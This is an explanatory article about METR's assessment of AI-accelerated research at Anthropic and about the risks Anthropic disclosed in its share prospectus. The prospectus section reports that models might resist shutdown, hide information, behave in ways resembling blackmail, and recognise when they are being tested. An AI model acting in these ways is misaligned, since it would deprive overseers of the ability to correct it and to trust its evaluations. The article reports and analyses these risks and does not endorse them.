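METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

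The benchmarks may also exaggerate general improvement because they contain tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR therefore thought the true factor could be between 1.3 and 3. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but wasn't confident of that.

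Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it looked from her colleagues' report as if Anthropic had crossed its threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A strict reading leaves more doubt. Suppose the old rate of progress was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would now be 1.2, so progress is twice the old rate but only about 1.7 times the rate expected without AI. With the same 80% share, the overall rate would have to reach about 2.7 to be twice the rate expected without AI, which is within METR's range but above its best estimate.

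Because of the word "expect", Anthropic can meet the threshold before the doubling has happened. In an amended share prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a laboratory's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the laboratory would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic did neither in November. It applied the stricter half of its own test, five days after an outside evaluator published a finding that would have been hard to ignore.

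Anthropic can continue after crossing the threshold, but it must carry out ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, systematically check its models' alignment, and improve its own attempts to break their safeguards. If the next Risk Report on these models contains important redactions, an outside reviewer must see an almost complete version and publish an assessment.

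Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry at this threshold. A developer should be able to show that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its security could withstand the strongest attackers, including governments. Anthropic hasn't promised to meet this standard on its own. Its promises to delay probably don't apply either, because OpenAI and Google are close behind, and Anthropic would have to delay only if it had strong evidence that every such competitor had contained the risk. The policy it replaced in February barred it from continuing to train or deploy such models without the required safeguards.

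The public also has to trust METR more than it should need to, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. The argument is fair, but also convenient for a company with trade secrets. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

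The access was still much better than for another METR review two weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic wrote its prospectus for people deciding whether to buy shares. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), the draft in September had about 80 pages of risk factors and 48 describing the business. The version filed in October had 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Page counts show little by themselves, but SpaceX, which owns xAI, had about 38 pages of risk factors in its earlier prospectus, although Musk has warned of human extinction for years.

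In the filing, Anthropic writes that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if they were "misused, replicated, weaponized" or allowed too much autonomy. The company adds that its models might resist being shut down, hide information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". Wang and Soni noted that few companies, if any, have warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

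Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats misalignment as an ordinary engineering problem. The filing's sentence about existential risk supports him, since it does not identify who builds the systems, misuses them or gives them autonomy. In his January essay, Amodei had written about AI exterminating humanity and named AI companies among the actors he feared.

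Risk factors exist to warn people that they might lose money, so they present many dangers in terms of harm to the company, even though this is an absurd way to describe the end of the world. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage saying that a serious incident at any AI company could lead to reputational damage, a public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business". AI advancing beyond Anthropic's ability to make it safe could also harm the business.

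The State of AI, a small industry site, had predicted that lawyers would describe the danger this way. It also pointed out that Anthropic couldn't safely play the danger down, because investors could compare the filing with Hubinger's public estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10%. Legal liability therefore pushed Anthropic both to mention existential risk and to describe it as cautiously as possible.

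On some points, the filing is more candid than the speeches. Anthropic told investors that its models' ability to recognise tests is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also said the returns on its safety spending were uncertain. It didn't disclose the amount, but earlier in September it had said that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

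Anthropic also warned that AI building its own successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Yet on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this recursive self-improvement. Amodei had written in September that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

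The two statements are compatible if all the companies slow down together, because Anthropic would not then lose to its rivals. Mowshowitz found the same condition in the filing, where Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but treats the rest of Amodei's plan as a matter for the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was part of staying at the frontier. The filing didn't rule out a slowdown, since Anthropic delayed its next model a few weeks after it, but the company would now have to explain any delay to investors who expected steady releases.

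Outside shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to go faster. According to Mowshowitz, a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This structure protects the company's leaders from investors who care only about profit, but it leaves the founders with nearly as much control as they had before the sale.

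The US Federal Trade Commission is examining Anthropic and OpenAI under its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies in a consumer-protection inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month.

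A subpoena doesn't establish wrongdoing, and the inquiry may be mostly about privacy. But a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't use could be deceiving its customers, regardless of what it has written in a voluntary framework. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.
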